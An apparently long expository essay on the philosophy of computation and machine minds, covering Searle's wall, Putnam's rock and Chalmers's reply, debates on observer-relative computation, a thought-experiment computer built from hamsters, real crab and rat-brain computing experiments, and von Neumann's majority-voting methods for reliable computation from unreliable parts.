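
So there is no fact about whether the circuit is really a NAND gate or a NOR gate. But the voltages in the table are the same under both conventions, and relabeling them won't make the output go high when both inputs are high. A functionalist can say that a mind depends on such patterns of cause and effect, not on the names we give their parts. People designed the circuit and chose its labels, but that doesn't show that the pattern exists only relative to them.

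### Searle's wall

Searle's Chinese room argument assumed that computers manipulate symbols, but denied that this gave the symbols any meaning. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle (1990) went further and argued that syntax is, in his phrase, not intrinsic to physics, because physical things are symbols only relative to someone who treats them that way.

Searle started from the fact that people can build computers out of almost anything. The philosopher Ned Block had described logic gates made of cats, mice and cheese. Carburettors can also be made of different materials, such as brass or steel, but they have to produce a certain physical effect, so nobody could make one out of pigeons. According to Searle, all computers have in common only that someone can assign 0s and 1s to their states, and anyone can do that to anything. He claimed that the wall behind him was running WordStar,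 a word processor of the time, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules had the same structure as the program. By the same reasoning, he said, a big enough wall would be running every program, including any that the brain runs.

Searle conceded that a stricter definition of computation, such as one requiring the right causal relations between states, could probably rule out the wall. The philosopher Preston notes that Searle considered the point about observers more fundamental. Searle compared computers with chairs. Objects in nature might be shaped like chairs, but they would function as chairs only for someone who used them that way. Similarly, we might find a pattern in the brain that matches a program, but calling it a computation would be an interpretation. A computer in a shop has users who interpret what it does, and Searle asked who the brain's user could be.

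Searle's comparison of computation to chairs both supports and weakens his argument. A chair-shaped rock is not a seat until somebody sits on it, but it can bear a person's weight whether or not anyone does. The property a functionalist needs in a computer is more like bearing weight than being a seat. Searle admitted that patterns with the structure of a program can be found in nature, so a functionalist could accept his use of the word "computation" and still say that the pattern is enough for a mind.

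Searle would answer that the pattern explains nothing, because only the physical medium has causal power. The voltages make the transistors switch, and the 0s and 1s contribute nothing. But a storm also has no power beyond that of its air and water, and storms do not depend on observers. Nor does his argument support the view that neurons are better than silicon at computing, since he held that neither brains nor chips compute anything in their own right.

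### Putnam's rock and Chalmers's reply

Putnam, who had proposed that mental states are states of an automaton, later argued against this view. In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), he claimed to prove that every ordinary open system, any object exposed to outside influences, implements every finite automaton. If so, a rock would have the organisation of a human mind. Chalmers set out the proof step by step and replied to it in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996).

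Take an automaton with two states, A and B, that alternates between them, and a rock that we watch from 12:00 to 12:07. Radiation and gravity act on the rock all the time, so Putnam assumed that it is never in exactly the same total physical condition twice. Let *s*₁ be the range of conditions it passes through in the first minute, *s*₂ the range in the second minute, and so on up to *s*₇. Now define

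*a* = *s*₁ or *s*₃ or *s*₅ or *s*₇

*b* = *s*₂ or *s*₄ or *s*₆

and let *a* stand for A and *b* for B. During those seven minutes the rock goes through *a*, *b*, *a*, *b*, *a*, *b*, *a*, exactly as the automaton requires. Different groupings would give any other sequence we liked. Bishop uses the same procedure to make a cup of tea run through the states of an automaton that supposedly makes a robot happy.

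Some critics object that *a* and *b* are not natural states. Chalmers does not rely on this objection, because he sees no objective line between natural and unnatural states that would support it. *A Perspective on Putnam's Realizability Theorem in the Context of Unconventional Computation* (2015) tries to draw such a line by looking for an algorithm that would identify the automaton a physical system "naturally" implements.

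Chalmers objects instead that the rock only happens to go through the right sequence. If a lorry had driven past at 12:03, the rock might have entered a state that the mapping does not cover. He argues that a system implementing an automaton must go into state *b* whenever it is in state *a*, however it got there, and that the same must hold for every transition in the automaton's table, including those that never occur.

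The requirement has most force when the automaton has inputs. Suppose that the two-state automaton changes state when it receives a 1 and stays as it is when it receives a 0. Its table has four entries:

- in A, receives 1: goes to B
- in A, receives 0: stays in A
- in B, receives 1: goes to A
- in B, receives 0: stays in B

If the input is 1 every minute, the automaton alternates as before and the rock seems to match it, but this run uses only two of the four entries. Suppose the input had been 0 in the fourth minute, with something chosen to count as an input to the rock. The automaton would have stayed in B. The rock would have either moved to *s*₅, which the mapping assigns to A, or entered a new condition that the mapping doesn't cover. By contrast, an engineer can test a storage circuit on a chip by holding the input low at any clock pulse and confirming that the stored digit doesn't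 change.

Chalmers concedes part of Putnam's result. An object can implement any automaton without inputs if it contains something that moves reliably through a series of states, like a clock, and something with many settings that stays where someone sets it, like a dial, and many objects contain both. He concludes that automata without inputs have too little structure to describe a mind, since a person could have acted differently if things had gone differently.

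Even specifying a machine's inputs does not settle which computation it performs. One machine might output 0 for any number it receives, while another tests whether the number is prime and then outputs 0 either way. If the first machine had a dial and kept a record of its inputs, someone could map the states of that record onto the steps of the second, and every conditional in the table would be true. Chalmers finds this result counterintuitive but accepts it.

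His solution is to describe a mind with an automaton whose state has many parts, [*S*¹, *S*², …, *S*ⁿ]. Each part must correspond to a separate region of the physical system, and the parts must be able to vary independently and affect one another as the table specifies. Only 100 two-valued parts have 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, more than 10³⁰, and each must lead to the right result. Very few objects could meet this condition by accident. A processor meets it because restoration makes its parts respond the same way each time.

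Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, replied that this test may be right for computing but is wrong for experience. He imagines a robot that sees a red square and, as functionalists suppose, experiences red because of its program. At each step, the program contains branches for inputs that do not arrive. Bishop replaces these branches one at a time with instructions to go to the next state. The robot still goes through the same states as before, so he asks at what point its experience would fade or disappear. If it never does, what the robot would have done with other inputs makes no difference to its experience, and Bishop concludes that, on the functionalist view, a cup of tea would have the same experience.

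This is a serious problem for computational functionalism, and appealing to reliable transitions does not solve it. It is hard to believe that an experience could depend on parts that stay idle throughout. The problem does not arise for cognitive capacities such as recognition, because a system that can give only one answer does not recognise anything. Bishop's last step is weaker than the others, because the robot's parts still act on one another in an organised way after all the replacements, and nothing in a cup of tea corresponds to those parts. A functionalist could therefore accept that the altered robot has experiences and deny that the tea does.

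### Computation without an interpreter

Chalmers leaves open whether the states in a mapping belong to the object or to the person who made the mapping. The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini answers this question with a mechanistic account of computation, in which a thing computes if it is a mechanism whose function is to manipulate certain states by a rule that depends only on differences between the states, not on what they are made of. Its parts count as computational because of what they do in the mechanism. The labels "0" and "1" are arbitrary, but the grouping of voltages into two kinds is not if the mechanism responds in the same way to all the voltages within a group, as a chip does because of signal restoration.

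Maley (2022) thinks, in *How (and Why) to Think that the Brain is Literally a Computer*, that a computer must also use representations. Otherwise lifts, light switches and deadbolts would be computers, since each implements a simple automaton. His test is whether a mechanism acts on the property that does the representing. A digital circuit can represent the number 86 by eight voltages in the pattern 01010110, and an analogue circuit by a single voltage of 86 volts. Changing those voltages in the right way is computing, but warming the circuit with a hair dryer is not.

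The test also applies to things that nobody designed. When a moth hears a bat, some of its neurons fire faster the louder the sound is. Other neurons respond to this rate by making the moth steer away or, if the bat is very near, fold its wings. The firing rate represents the bat's distance, though no engineer chose that meaning. Maley concludes that brains literally compute, though probably in an analogue way. On his account, the moth still differs from most chips, because people decide what a chip's voltages represent.

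In *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026), Alexander Lerchner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that computation presupposes experience and so cannot produce it. He accepts that a transistor can settle into stable states on its own, which he calls discretisation. But he says computation also requires someone to decide that a whole range of physical states counts as the same symbol, which he calls alphabetisation. For example, a rise from 2.0 to 2.1 volts is a physical change, but it makes no difference to the computation because people have agreed to treat the two voltages as the same. He argues that only a being that already has experiences could make such a decision.

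To show that the symbols are not in the machine, Lerchner imagines a device that steps through a series of voltages. Depending on the key we use, the series could represent a tune, the same tune backwards or a list of share prices, and nothing about the voltages makes one reading more correct than another. Like Searle, he accepts that artificial minds are possible, provided they depend on the machine's physical constitution and not on its program.

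Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, agree with Lerchner about the tune but think that his conclusion does not follow. They separate three things a scientist does in describing a system. The first is attaching labels, which are arbitrary. Calling a voltage a musical note, for example, does not predict what will happen if someone alters a variable. The second is choosing where the system begins and ends, which variables to measure and which changes to try. These choices are up to the scientist, but they can turn out to be mistaken because they do lead to such predictions. The third is finding the level of detail at which the system's causal organisation shows up best, once the variables are settled. Ma and Kanai argue that the system's own behaviour determines this level.

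Ma and Kanai propose two conditions that any computational basis for experience must meet. It must stay the same when the system's variables are renamed, as a triangle's angles stay the same when we swap the axes of a graph. It must also consist of parts that constrain one another and respond in a characteristic way to interventions. A small Hopfield network, in which each unit affects the others until they settle into a stored pattern, meets both conditions. If someone changes one unit slightly, the others correct it, and a large enough change sends the network to a different pattern. A lookup table with the same inputs and outputs fails because nothing in it corresponds to these interactions. Meeting the conditions does not make a system conscious, and Ma and Kanai do not think the Hopfield network is a plausible candidate.

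Ma and Kanai's reply to Lerchner succeeds on the main point. Lerchner's tune is a single series of states, but an engineer who wants to know what a circuit does will also ask what it would have done under other conditions. Treating 2.0 and 2.1 volts as equivalent in a gate is also more than a convention, because the gate gives almost the same output for both. Part of the remaining disagreement is about the word "computation". Lerchner could call an organisation that exists without an interpreter physics rather than computation, and Ma and Kanai acknowledge that some readers will want to use the words that way.

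A harder problem is that one system can have several organisations at once. Shagrir makes this objection to Chalmers in *Computation, Implementation, Cognition*. A gate with three voltage levels could output high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. If we count low and medium as 0, the gate computes AND, since its output is 1 only if both inputs are 1. If we count medium and high as 1, it computes OR. Both descriptions hold for every possible input, so Chalmers's requirement excludes neither. If a machine had two organisations at once and each were enough for a mind, the machine would have two minds.

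Ma and Kanai's remedy is to choose the level of detail using a measure of causal structure. One candidate is *effective information*, the number of bits the output carries about the input when an experimenter sets the inputs to every possible combination equally often. For the gate with three levels, the nine combinations give one high output, one low output and seven medium ones, which comes to about 0.99 bits. Under either two-level description, one of the four combinations gives a different output from the other three, which comes to about 0.81 bits. The three-level description has the higher value, so it is chosen over both AND and OR.

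This is progress because it gives a definite answer where there seemed to be none. But Ma and Kanai acknowledge that other measures may select different levels of detail in the same system. Someone has to choose a measure, and the choice depends on what that person takes experience to be. Ma and Kanai have shown that a computation can be a fact about a machine even though people chose the machine's labels. They do not claim to have shown that digital chips can have the kind of organisation that experience requires.

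### Trained networks

Artificial neural networks complicate the idea that engineers choose everything a chip does. Such a network passes numbers through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes on some function of the total. Programmers write this arithmetic, but they do not write the weights, which usually start out random. During training, a program measures the error *L* in the network's output and adjusts each weight *w* to make the error a little smaller:

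*w* ← *w* − *η* (∂*L*/∂*w*)

Here ∂*L*/∂*w* is the rate at which the error changes as the weight changes, and *η* sets the size of the step. After many steps the network may recognise faces or translate Polish, although nobody programmed a method for doing so. Networks that learn to classify photographs often develop units that respond to edges at particular angles, without being designed to. To find out how a trained network works, researchers have to change numbers inside it and observe the effects, much as neuroscientists stimulate or silence parts of a brain.

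A trained network is therefore only partly designed by people. Engineers designed its gates and arithmetic and chose the examples and the measure of error, but training produced the organisation that enables it to recognise things.

Lerchner replies that the weights are still symbols, because the chip stores each one as a number in a standard format that people invented. That is correct, but the format determines only how voltages encode a weight. Researchers discover after training which weights affect which others and how the output would change if one weight changed.

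Ma and Kanai have a different reservation about the transformer, the type of network behind most chatbots. Its internal activity is brief, and it carries information from one step to the next mainly through stored text or other memory outside that activity. They conclude that it lacks an organisation that sustains itself from one session to the next, however complicated each step may be. This criticism concerns the transformer's design rather than silicon, since a Hopfield network on the same chip would keep acting on its own states.

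The organisation of a brain also comes from outside it. Over hundreds of millions of years, natural selection favoured some of the genes that guide brain growth over others. Humans have roughly 20,000 protein-coding genes and more than 80 billion neurons, so there cannot be a separate gene for each connection. Experience then strengthens some connections and removes others. If a system could not support a mind because its organisation came from outside, then brains could not support minds either.

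Evolution has no goal, though, whereas people decide what a network's training will reward. Training also changes the hardware less than learning changes a brain. When an animal learns, its synapses change physically, in cells that also keep themselves alive. Training a network changes the numbers in memory but leaves the transistors as they were. Anyone can copy those numbers to a chip of a different design, and the network will behave almost exactly as before.

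## A computer made of living hamsters

A program can move from one chip to another because it depends only on how the parts affect one another, so the parts need not be silicon and could even be alive. In a building full of hamsters in narrow runs, for example, a hamster at the end of a run could stand for 1 and an empty end for 0. As the hamsters ran for their food, they would open and close doors for others, and the pattern of arrivals would carry out a program.

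The hamster computer has no known author, but philosophers have described similar machines. Block, in *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, draws an AND gate made of a cat, three mice and some cheese. The cat is on a leash that lifts a physical gate when pulled hard enough. Seeing one mouse does not make the cat pull that hard, but seeing two does, and the third mouse can then reach its cheese. A fed mouse counts as 1 and a hungry mouse as 0. Searle mentions this AND gate along with cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn's suggestion that trained pigeons could peck out the steps of a Turing machine, the simple abstract computer that theorists use to define computation.

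A brain and a chip differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell which difference matters. A hamster computer could follow the same circuit diagram as the chip, so the main difference between the two would be that the hamster computer's parts are alive.

### Building one gate

The most useful gate to build is NAND, since every other gate can be made from NAND gates. The hamster version has a chamber with two entrances and a separate exit run beside it. The chamber floor is a plate on a spring that sinks under the weight of two hamsters but not one. A third hamster waits at the start of the exit run, with an open door between it and food at the far end. If the plate sinks, a lever shuts the door.

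A bell starts each step. Ten seconds later, the output is 1 if a hamster is at the far end of the exit run and 0 if not. If the chamber holds one hamster or none, the third hamster reaches the food and the output is 1. If it holds two, the door closes and the output is 0.

Each gate's output is a hamster at the end of a run, so it can be an input to another gate. Circuits often send one output to several gates, though, and a hamster can be in only one place. In the five-gate adder described earlier, the first gate's output goes to four inputs, so the arriving hamster would have to press a lever that released four more. Food takes the place of the power supply, since each output is a fresh, hungry hamster rather than one that went in. Adding 1 and 1 would take at least thirty seconds, because the longest route through the adder passes through three gates.

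The computer works only if the hamsters run when the bell rings. A hamster asleep in the exit run gives 0 when the answer should be 1. A keeper who knows that most of them sleep at noon can predict the wrong answers then, but they will still be wrong. A hamster that has just eaten has little reason to run, and one that eats too much may grow heavy enough to sink a plate alone.

A slammed door could frighten every hamster within earshot into freezing at the same moment. This is worse than scattered mistakes because redundancy, the use of spare parts to outvote faulty ones, works best when the parts fail separately.

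Hamsters also learn, so one that has met a closed door twenty times in a row may stop trying, and the gate's output then depends on its history as well as its inputs. When a hamster in an exit run dies, the output stays at 0 until someone replaces the animal. Chips can also fail this way, which engineers call a stuck-at fault.

Block remarks that someone could build an adder in which each gate was a whole computer, though it would be silly to waste a computer on such a simple task. A hamster gate is wasteful in the same way, because it needs almost nothing a hamster can do, and much of the rest interferes with its operation.

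### How large and how slow

Suppose that one hamster could do the work of one of the brain's roughly 86 billion neurons, that the computer has to update every neuron once for each millisecond of brain activity, and that each update takes ten seconds. One second of brain activity then needs 1,000 updates:

1,000 × 10 seconds = 10,000 seconds ≈ 2.8 hours

The computer would need about ten hamsters for every person on Earth and would run 10,000 times slower than a brain, so a minute of thought would take a week. If each hamster worked for two years, the keepers would have to replace the whole population after every hour and three quarters of thought.

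These assumptions are generous. A typical neuron receives signals from thousands of others, while the gate described above has two inputs, so imitating one neuron would take many hamsters. Even 86 billion hamsters, with a tenth of a square metre each, would cover 8,600 square kilometres, roughly the area of Corsica, and no hamster could carry a signal across that area in ten seconds.

Slowness would ruin many cognitive capacities. If the builders connected the hamster brain to a camera, it could not recognise a thrown ball before the ball landed. But slowness may not prevent experience. *The hard problem and the measurement problem* (2020) argues that a computer simulating conscious agents could be arbitrarily slow, as long as the simulation is closed, meaning that the agents live in a simulated world that slows down with them. By the same reasoning, a wooden mechanism that reads and rewrites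 marks in sand could contain agents with humanlike experiences.

This argument assumes that a fast computer could contain such agents, so it will not persuade anyone who doubts that. But a functionalist who accepts this for fast silicon has no good reason to deny it for a hamster computer just because it is slow.

### If the program is what matters

Functionalists can use the hamster computer to argue that a mind does not need living parts:

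1. Whether a system runs a program depends only on how its states lead to one another.
2. In suitable runs, the states of the hamsters could lead to one another just as the states of a chip do.
3. So hamsters and silicon could run the same program.
4. Running the right program is enough for a mind.
5. So if either machine ran that program, it would have a mind, and we prefer silicon only because it is more reliable and convenient.

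Block's example of the cat and mice supports the first three steps. Block presents it beside an electrical AND gate to show that the hardware is irrelevant to a description of the computation. Two gates are equivalent if they give the same output for each input, but larger systems must also go through the same internal steps. Block compares two multipliers that always give the same answers but run different programs, because one works in decimal throughout and the other converts to binary and back. The hamsters would therefore have to follow the chip's steps as well as give its answers.

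A hamster computer needs some reliability to run the chip's program at all, and only reliability beyond that is a convenience. Chalmers's account of implementation requires reliable transitions, so a hamster gate that gives the right output half the time is hardly a NAND gate. Putnam's automata allow for chance, so the hamsters might count as running a probabilistic program, but it would not be the chip's program.

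The larger gap is in the fourth step, computational functionalism. *Testing the Machine Consciousness Hypothesis* (2025) distinguishes a strong form of computationalism, which says that minds are computational systems, from a weak form, which says that cognitive science has to describe them in computational terms. Only the strong form implies that the material does not matter. Someone could accept the weak form, agree that hamsters can run any program, and still doubt that a mind would result. Seth rejects the fourth step in the case of experience, and the design of the gates could not show that he is wrong.

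SelfAwarePatterns' *Does consciousness require biology?* (2025), a blog post, describes a new paper in which Block argues that many theories of consciousness overlook a serious alternative. Experience might require both the brain's computations and the biological processes that carry them out, which he calls "subcomputational". If so, the cat-and-mouse gate and the electrical gate could be equivalent for computing without being equally suitable for building a mind.

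One objection is that these biological processes may themselves be computations on a smaller scale. Block replies that at a small enough scale, we reach something that is not a computation. He is probably right, but the same is true of a chip. He needs a reason to think that what lies beneath the computation in a neuron contributes to experience, when what lies beneath it in a transistor does not.

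### If the program comes from outside

The same thought experiment can support a much less friendly view of machine minds:

1. Silicon does not add numbers or play chess until engineers arrange it to do so.
2. Engineers choose silicon because it adds nothing of its own to the computation.
3. So the computation belongs to the arrangement and not to the silicon.
4. The same arrangement would force the same computation on hamsters, and whatever they did of their own accord would only cause errors.
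5. So the computation would be no more the hamsters' than it is the silicon's, and it would gain nothing from their being alive.

On this view, a brain is different because its activity is what its cells do as they live, not something imposed on them.

The argument helps biological naturalists with the awkward case of the hamster computer, whose parts all metabolize and produce themselves. Few people would think it a better candidate for a mind than a chip with the same circuit. Biological naturalists can answer that being made of living things is not enough. The computer as a whole does not produce itself, and nothing in its program depends on whether the hamsters do. If life matters to mind, it has to be involved in the mental process itself.

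The closest published argument is Searle's, which holds that nothing computes except relative to an observer. Searle complained that believers in the computer model were delighted by examples of computers made from cats and pigeons when they should have been worried. His conclusion is broader than the hamster argument requires, because someone could accept that the plates and doors form a NAND gate regardless of any observer and still say that the computation isn't the hamsters' own.

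Silicon does add something of its own. Signal restoration hides the differences between transistors, but a chip still depends on the properties they share, which not every material can provide. Likewise, the hamster gate would not work without the hamsters' appetites.

It is also unclear why it matters whether the computation belongs to the parts. No single hamster in the building is adding, but a person can add even though no single neuron in their head does. The fact that the organisation came from outside doesn't rule out a mental process either, since the same is true of brains. The argument needs the further premise that a process can be mental only if it grows out of what the parts do for themselves. A biological naturalist could reasonably believe this, but the hamsters provide no evidence for it.

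In both arguments, the program is the same whether or not its parts are alive, but they differ on whether the program is what makes a mind. The hamsters presumably have minds, as do the people in Block's better-known example of a brain made from the population of China, but that would not give the computer a mind.

### Real computers made of organisms

Some computations have to be forced on an organism much more than others. Adamatzky, Harding and colleagues (2017), in *Computers from plants we never made. Speculations*, write that researchers have to "persuade" plants to solve problems outside their usual range. They can alter the plant's physical properties or choose a problem that resembles something the plant already does. In one experiment they describe, maize roots grew into a forked channel. With water in both branches, the roots divided arbitrarily between them, but when one branch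 also held ether, which attracts roots, they all grew into that one. In more complicated mazes, with only gravity to guide them, roots often got stuck midway.

The slime mould *Physarum* is a single cell that can grow to tens of centimetres across. It connects scattered food with a network of tubes and adjusts the network to reduce the work of moving material around its body. Researchers have interpreted these networks as solutions to routing problems. Vallverdú, Castro and colleagues (2018), in *Slime mould*, object to treating the organism as a mere electronic component and argue that it has a minimal form of cognition. Even if it has no cognition, the slime mould is a poor fit for the argument that a computation comes from outside the system. People choose where to put the food and how to read the result, but the slime mould connects the food efficiently for its own benefit.

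The closest real counterpart to the hamster gate used crabs. In *Robust Soldier Crab Ball Gate* (2012), Gunji, Nishiyama and Adamatzky studied soldier crabs, which cross the tidal flats of southern Japan in swarms of up to hundreds of thousands. The crabs in a swarm constantly change places, but the swarm holds together. Gunji and colleagues reasoned that swarms could act like billiard balls, which can carry out logic by colliding.

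Their AND gate has two entrances and three exits. A swarm that enters alone should go straight through to an outer exit. Two swarms that enter together should merge and leave by the central exit. In a computer simulation with forty crabs in each swarm, AND, OR and NOT gates all worked every time. When Gunji and colleagues added random disturbances to the simulated AND gate, it became only slightly less reliable.

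The researchers tested only the AND gate with live crabs. They gave the crabs a cork floor and about two minutes to settle, then opened the gate and stood up an orange plate to frighten them along the corridor. Soldier crabs flee from shadows because birds cast almost the only moving shadows on the open flats. The crab gate relied on fear, which would stop a hamster gate from working.

Gunji and colleagues read the result by comparing the numbers of crabs at the two outer exits. A difference of more than four crabs, a tenth of the total, meant 0, and anything less meant 1. Over 21 trials, the gate was right 81 per cent of the time when only the first input was on, 76 per cent when only the second was on, and 52 per cent when both were on, which is about the rate expected by chance. The rule also leaves out the central exit. Applied literally, it would give 1 for a gate with no crabs in it,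 although the AND of two 0s is 0.

These gates would also be hard to connect. An input of 1 was a swarm of forty crabs when the other input was 0, but only twenty when both inputs were 1. An output can feed the next gate only if a 1 is represented the same way throughout the circuit. Gunji and colleagues described the live experiment as preliminary, and it is best read as evidence that crabs can make a rough gate under the right conditions. The claim that such gates are robust is based on the simulation.

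### Linked rat brains

Rats have come closer than crabs to serving as parts of a working computer. In *Building an organic computing device with multiple interconnected brains*, Pais-Vieira, Chiuffa and colleagues (2015) implanted electrodes in the area of the cortex that handles touch in sixteen rats. The electrodes could record the firing of nearby neurons and deliver small pulses of current, which served as artificial touches. The researchers combined three or four rats into each of what they called Brainets, which used 15 to 66 neurons in total.

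In the simplest task, four thirsty rats had to synchronise their brain activity. All four received the same train of 20 pulses, and a computer measured how closely each rat's firing followed the average of the other three over the next second. If the correlation was at least 0.2 for three or more of the rats, all four got water. They succeeded in 58 per cent of trials. The rate was 46 per cent both in sessions before the task, with neither pulses nor water, and in sessions afterwards, when the rats could earn water but received no pulses. With training, the success rate on the task rose from 55 per cent in the first six days to 62 per cent in the last six.

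Synchronisation exceeded chance only when the rats were awake and expected a reward. The success rate fell to 31 per cent when awake rats received pulses but no water, and was 39 per cent under anaesthesia. No signals passed from one brain to another in this task. The rats shared a cue and a reward, and those in the same chamber could see each other through a clear panel. They also tended to move their whiskers and lick after the pulses, and the measure of activity is a good indicator of both. Much of the synchrony may have come from four rats getting ready to drink at the same time.

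Next, the rats had to distinguish the original train of pulses from two short bursts of four. At first, synchronised activity in the Brainet stood for the longer train and unsynchronised activity for the bursts, and the answer was right 61 per cent of the time. Pais-Vieira and colleagues then wrote a program that learned which neurons best distinguished the patterns and gave those neurons more weight, which raised the score to 74 per cent. They also sent the pixels of a two-colour picture one at a time and got back an image that was 87 per cent correct.

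For the memory task, the researchers sent one of the two patterns to a first rat. A computer read the pattern from the rat's neural activity, then sent the corresponding pulses to a second rat in the next trial, a third in the trial after that, and finally back to the first. The memory counted as recovered only if all four readings were correct.

In the first step of the logic task, two pairs of rats each received a pattern, and the computer decoded which pattern each pair had received. In the second step, the computer sent all four rats one pattern if the two decoded patterns matched and the other if they differed, then decoded it from the combined activity of the four brains. A block of trials counted as correct only if all three decoded patterns were correct.

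| Task | Linked rats | Linked rats, no pulses | Individual rats | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinguishing two patterns | 74% | 54% | 61% | 50% |
| Memory over four trials | 35% | 8% | 16% | 6.25% |
| Two-step logic | 45% | 23% | 30% | 12.5% |

The linked rats beat individual rats on every task, largely because several brains supplied overlapping information about the same pulses. We would expect the low scores for memory and logic if the rats were doing the same thing each time. If each reading is right 77 per cent of the time, four in a row will all be right about 35 per cent of the time (0.77⁴) and three about 46 per cent (0.77³). The rats contributed different responses to two patterns of pulses, and the tasks differed mainly in what the computer did with them.

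The computer decoded the neurons' activity, routed the signals and stored the answer between trials in the memory task. It also checked whether the two pairs of rats had given the same answer, which was the only logical operation in the logic task. In another experiment, three rats "forecast" rain from changes in temperature and air pressure with 41 per cent accuracy, compared with 17 per cent without pulses. There too, the researchers had written the rule connecting the weather to the rain, and the computer applied it. The computer could have done all these tasks perfectly without the rats.

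Pais-Vieira and colleagues argue that the rats did more than react automatically to the current. Performance depended on training and dropped when the rats groomed themselves instead of attending to the task. Anaesthesia reduced the score for distinguishing the patterns from 74 to 61 per cent. That is still above the 54 per cent the Brainet scored without pulses, so some of the response was probably automatic, although the anaesthetised score comes from only two sessions. The rest seems to have depended on the rats being awake and wanting water.

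The rats' thirst and attention made them better components, which counts against the claim that whatever living parts do on their own can only cause errors in a computation. Pais-Vieira and colleagues expect linked brains to be better suited to the problems animals face in their natural surroundings than to the usual tasks of digital machines. Such a computer would use what the animals perceive and want, whereas the hamster gate only needs them to run when the bell rings.

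## Reliable computation from unreliable parts

Some of the animals in a hamster computer will sleep through the bell. Suppose that each gate errs one time in ten, and that the computer stores a digit by passing it from gate to gate, once per bell. Every pass has a 10 per cent chance of flipping the digit, and a second flip puts it right again. After *s* passes, the digit is correct with probability

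½ + ½ × 0.8ˢ.

After ten passes, the chance of a correct result is about 55 per cent, barely better than tossing a coin. A useful program might need thousands of passes, so hamsters seem far too unreliable to use as computer parts.

The mathematician John von Neumann took up this problem in lectures at the California Institute of Technology in January 1952, published in 1956. According to *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (2025), he guessed that it could be solved because animal brains carry out long chains of computation with noisy parts. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952), he showed how to stop the errors from building up.

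### Taking a majority

The basic method is to give the same inputs to several copies of a machine and accept the answer that most of them give. With three copies, the majority is wrong if all three err or if exactly two do, which can happen in three ways. If each copy errs independently with probability *p*, the chance of a wrong majority is

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ = 3*p*² − 2*p*³.

An error rate of 10 per cent therefore falls to 0.03 − 0.002 = 0.028, or 2.8 per cent. Five copies reduce it to about 0.9 per cent, and eleven to about 0.03 per cent, or one mistake in roughly 3,400 runs. Voting does not help if each copy is only guessing, since the formula gives ½ when *p* is ½.

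These figures assume that the votes are counted without error. A human keeper could count the votes on the final answer, but errors would build up long before then unless the computer also voted on intermediate results, and hamsters would have to count those votes.

A hamster voter is built like the hamster NAND gate, except that its chamber has a third entrance and its door starts shut. If two or three hamsters arrive, the lever opens the door. The voter can also fail, because the hamster waiting to run may be asleep.

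### When the voters make mistakes

Let *e* be the chance that a voter gives the wrong output, and *x* the chance that any one of its three inputs is wrong. The majority of the inputs is wrong with probability *m* = 3*x*² − 2*x*³. The output is wrong if the majority is wrong and the voter works, or if the majority is right and the voter errs:

(1 − *e*)*m* + *e*(1 − *m*) = *e* + (1 − 2*e*)(3*x*² − 2*x*³)

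This becomes *x* in the next round of voting. The table compares good voters that start with bad inputs and poor voters that start with good inputs.

| Rounds of voting | Error with good voters (*e* = 5%) | Error with poor voters (*e* = 20%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 5% |
| 1 | 24.4% | 20.4% |
| 2 | 18.5% | 26.5% |
| 4 | 9.2% | 33.3% |
| 8 | 5.9% | 40.1% |

With the good voters, the error rate settles at 5.9 per cent. It can never fall below 5 per cent, because nothing corrects the last voter's mistakes. With the poor voters, the error rate keeps rising towards one half, where the output is unrelated to the input.

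The dividing line is *e* = 1/6, or about 16.7 per cent. When the inputs are only slightly better than guesses, a perfect vote makes their advantage over guessing 1.5 times as large, and the voter's own mistakes then multiply the advantage by 1 − 2*e*. The advantage grows only if 1.5(1 − 2*e*) is more than 1, which means that *e* must be less than 1/6. Below that limit, the error rate settles at

½(1 − √((1 − 6*e*) / (1 − 2*e*))).

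At or above the limit, it drifts to one half however good the inputs were.

A voter's three inputs should all agree, but a computer also needs gates whose inputs are supposed to differ, and in those gates the input errors can add up. Von Neumann's first complete design therefore worked only if each part erred less than 0.73 per cent of the time. Each step added to the longest chain in the computation also roughly tripled the number of parts needed. A chain of 160 steps would need about 2 × 10⁷⁶ parts, which he compared to the number of electrons in the universe.

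### The limit for two-input gates

Later mathematicians worked out how much error the gates could tolerate under the best possible design. As Unger (2007), in *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates*, recounts, William Evans and Nicholas Pippenger showed that two-input NAND gates can compute any function, with an error rate that stays safely below one half, if each gate errs with a probability below

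(3 − √7) / 4 ≈ 0.0886,

or about 8.9 per cent. Unger proved that no other two-input gates can do better in a *formula*, a circuit in which each gate's output goes to only one place. The five-gate adder is not a formula, since its first gate feeds four inputs. Unger conjectured that the same limit holds for all circuits but did not prove it. Gates with more inputs tolerate more error. The limit is 1/6 for gates with three inputs and about 23 per cent for gates with five.

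The live crab gate gave the wrong output in 19 to 48 per cent of trials, depending on the inputs, which is well above the two-input limit. A majority vote among many copies of the gate could still correct a single answer if a faultless outside device counted the votes. If the gate was right 52 per cent of the time when both inputs were on, about 3,400 copies would bring the error down to 1 per cent. But the 52 per cent figure comes from 21 trials, too few to show that the gate did better than guessing.

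Hamster gates would have to work more than 91 times in 100. That seems possible for hungry, well-trained animals, but the mathematical model does not fit them exactly because their errors go in only one direction. A sleeping hamster can turn a 1 into a 0, but a hamster cannot turn a 0 into a 1 because it cannot get through a shut door. Von Neumann admitted that a constant error rate was unrealistic even for neurons. The rate might depend on the inputs, change over time and differ between neurons, and he did not do that harder calculation.

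### What redundancy costs

To avoid the rapid growth in the number of parts, von Neumann proposed a second design, *multiplexing*. A bundle of *N* wires replaces each wire, and many gates working side by side replace each gate. If at least 93 per cent of the wires in a bundle are active, the bundle stands for 1, and if at most 7 per cent are active, it stands for 0. Anything in between counts as a malfunction. After each operation, further layers of gates bring the bundle back towards having all or none of its wires active, much as signal restoration in a chip brings a voltage back towards its high or low level.

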